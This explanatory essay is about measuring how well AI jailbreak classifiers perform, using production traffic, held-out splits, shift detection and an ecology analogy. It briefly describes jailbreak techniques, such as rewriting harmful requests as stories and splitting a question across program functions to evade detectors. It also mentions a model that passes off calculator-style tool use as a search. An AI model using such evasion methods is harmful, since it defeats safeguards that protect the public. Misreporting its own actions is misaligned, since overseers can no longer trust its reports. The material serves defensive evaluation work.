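Anthropic tested a classifier on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the classifier ran as a "shadow deployment", which normally means a system scores traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so its false-positive rate on that traffic can't have been much above 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. But the flag rate doesn't show how many attacks the classifier missed. Anthropic looked for those by paying people to try to get past it.

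Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used random traffic in a sampling-aware split. They took some of their ordinary harmless training prompts from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. For these harmless prompts, they also used only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set. The attacks, however, came from experts, known jailbreak methods and language models, so the detection rates are less closely tied to real use than the false-positive rates.

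OpenAI compared random production prompts with deliberately selected ones, although it was testing a language model's behaviour rather than a classifier. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model answer them, and measured how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with those after release.

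When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is good evidence for random sampling when the aim is to predict ordinary behaviour.

The random sample was less good at predicting exact rates. On average, it did no better than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, on a behaviour in which the model uses a web tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked mattered much less.

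Williams and colleagues excluded some traffic even from this sample, namely business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Someone planning a serious crime might well choose a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and that it doesn't replace adversarial testing.

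Outside evaluators usually can't sample production traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute. Although the conversations were two to three years old, they predicted production rates to within a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, which are largely absent from WildChat.

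### Can a classifier tell collected cases from target cases?

A developer can check how much unlabelled traffic differs from the collected data. They mix the two, train a classifier to predict which pool each case came from, and test it on held-out cases. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier detected no difference.

The same classifier can supply importance weights. In the two-type example, encoded attacks make up 20% of the collected pool and 50% of the target pool. If the pools are the same size, the odds that an attack came from the target pool are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an encoded attack and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a role-play attack. These odds have a ratio of four to one, as do the weights of 5 and 1.25.

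But the AUC doesn't measure how wrong a random split would be. In this example, the best possible classifier has an AUC of only 0.65, yet the random split overstates the detection rate by 13.5 points. The AUC can also be high when the error is small. Fomin could nearly always identify a prompt's source dataset, but some of the differences that made this possible may have no effect on how hard an attack is to detect. When the pools are that easy to separate, the weights also become extreme and the effective sample size falls sharply.

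The check is most useful for harmless prompts, because raw traffic is an almost pure sample of them. It is much less useful for attacks, because a classifier that compares collected attacks with raw traffic will mainly learn to tell attacks from harmless prompts. The comparison would need a random sample of real attacks, which requires expensive labelling.

A result near chance can also hide rare differences. OpenAI used a discriminator to compare simulated coding sessions with real ones. After the simulation was improved, the simulated sessions passed as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%, where 50% would mean the discriminator could not tell them apart. Typical sessions therefore look alike to that discriminator, but a difference in one session in ten thousand would hardly change the figure.

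Developers can also monitor for changes in input after release. The methods in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) raised an alarm after 91.5% of the input changes the researchers introduced, and in 5.6% of the control streams with no change. An alarm doesn't show whether the classifier has started making more errors, so it is a good reason to label new data and check.

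### The objection from map-making

Ecologists have argued for years about whether placing test data far from training data makes tests too hard. They measure something at a few locations, such as the amount of living plant material in a forest, and train a model to predict it everywhere else. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a random split puts many test points next to similar training points. Some researchers therefore keep test points far from all training points. In one study of central African forests, the model explained between 14% and 53% of the variation, depending on the test.

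Wadoux and colleagues tested this approach on an area of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing map as the truth, so they could calculate each model's real error. They drew 500 training locations, estimated the model's error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three patterns of locations.

Ordinary cross-validation was nearly right when the training locations were spread evenly or at random, and too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic with all three patterns. One of them removed every training point within 350 km of the test point, although most places on an evenly sampled map have a training point much closer than that. A separate random sample of locations gave the right answer on average with all three patterns. Wadoux and colleagues concluded that researchers should assess maps with probability samples, not spatial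 cross-validation.

Some replies narrowed the disagreement. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) reports that spatial separation is useful for judging a model, but that this result is unlikely to apply to judging the accuracy of a map. It also mentions a proposal to weight results by how densely each area was sampled, which some of the original objectors, de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), made in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*.

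In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) argue that the test should be as hard as the real task but no harder. They measure the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training point, then choose a split in which the distances between test and training points have a similar distribution. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes one way to do this, by grouping the data into different numbers of clusters and merging the clusters into folds.

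Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with two more patterns of training locations. Their matched splits gave reliable estimates except when the model had to map an entirely new region, where both the matched and the spatial splits gave overly optimistic estimates. The researchers therefore recommend claiming accuracy only for places similar to those in the training data, and they agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample guarantees an unbiased estimate.

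The objection also applies to prompts. Holding out a whole dataset, like holding out a region, can give an estimate that is too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how similar real prompts are to the training prompts. A developer could measure how far prompts in real traffic are from their nearest training prompts and build a test set whose distances match.

Matching distances would be harder for prompts than for maps. A map-maker already has data such as climate and altitude for every location, but tomorrow's prompts don't exist yet. There is also no agreed measure of distance between prompts that reflects how hard they are to classify. And because nearly all traffic is harmless, matching its distances would mostly produce a realistic test of false alarms. The test would be less realistic for attacks, because attackers have a reason to write prompts far from anything in the training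 data.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these methods estimate performance on a population that doesn't depend on the classifier, but attackers respond to what a detector catches. If everyone in the two-type example switched to encoded attacks, the detection rate would fall from 72.5% to 50%, even though the detector hadn't changed and the original estimate was correct. A split by date includes attackers' responses to earlier defences, but not their response to the detector being tested.

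A modest rewrite can be enough to get past a detector. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short cyberattack requests, but 42.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote such requests as parts of a story. Gemini did this in a single attempt, so an attacker who could keep trying might do better. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

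Persistent attackers also invent methods that no earlier dataset contains. When Anthropic invited people to attack an older version of its classifiers, some attackers split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Anthropic changed the design in response and measures the result by how hard successful attacks are to find. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the version Anthropic tested on live traffic.

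Those figures depend on who is searching and how hard they try. For an intermediate version, nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the target questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.
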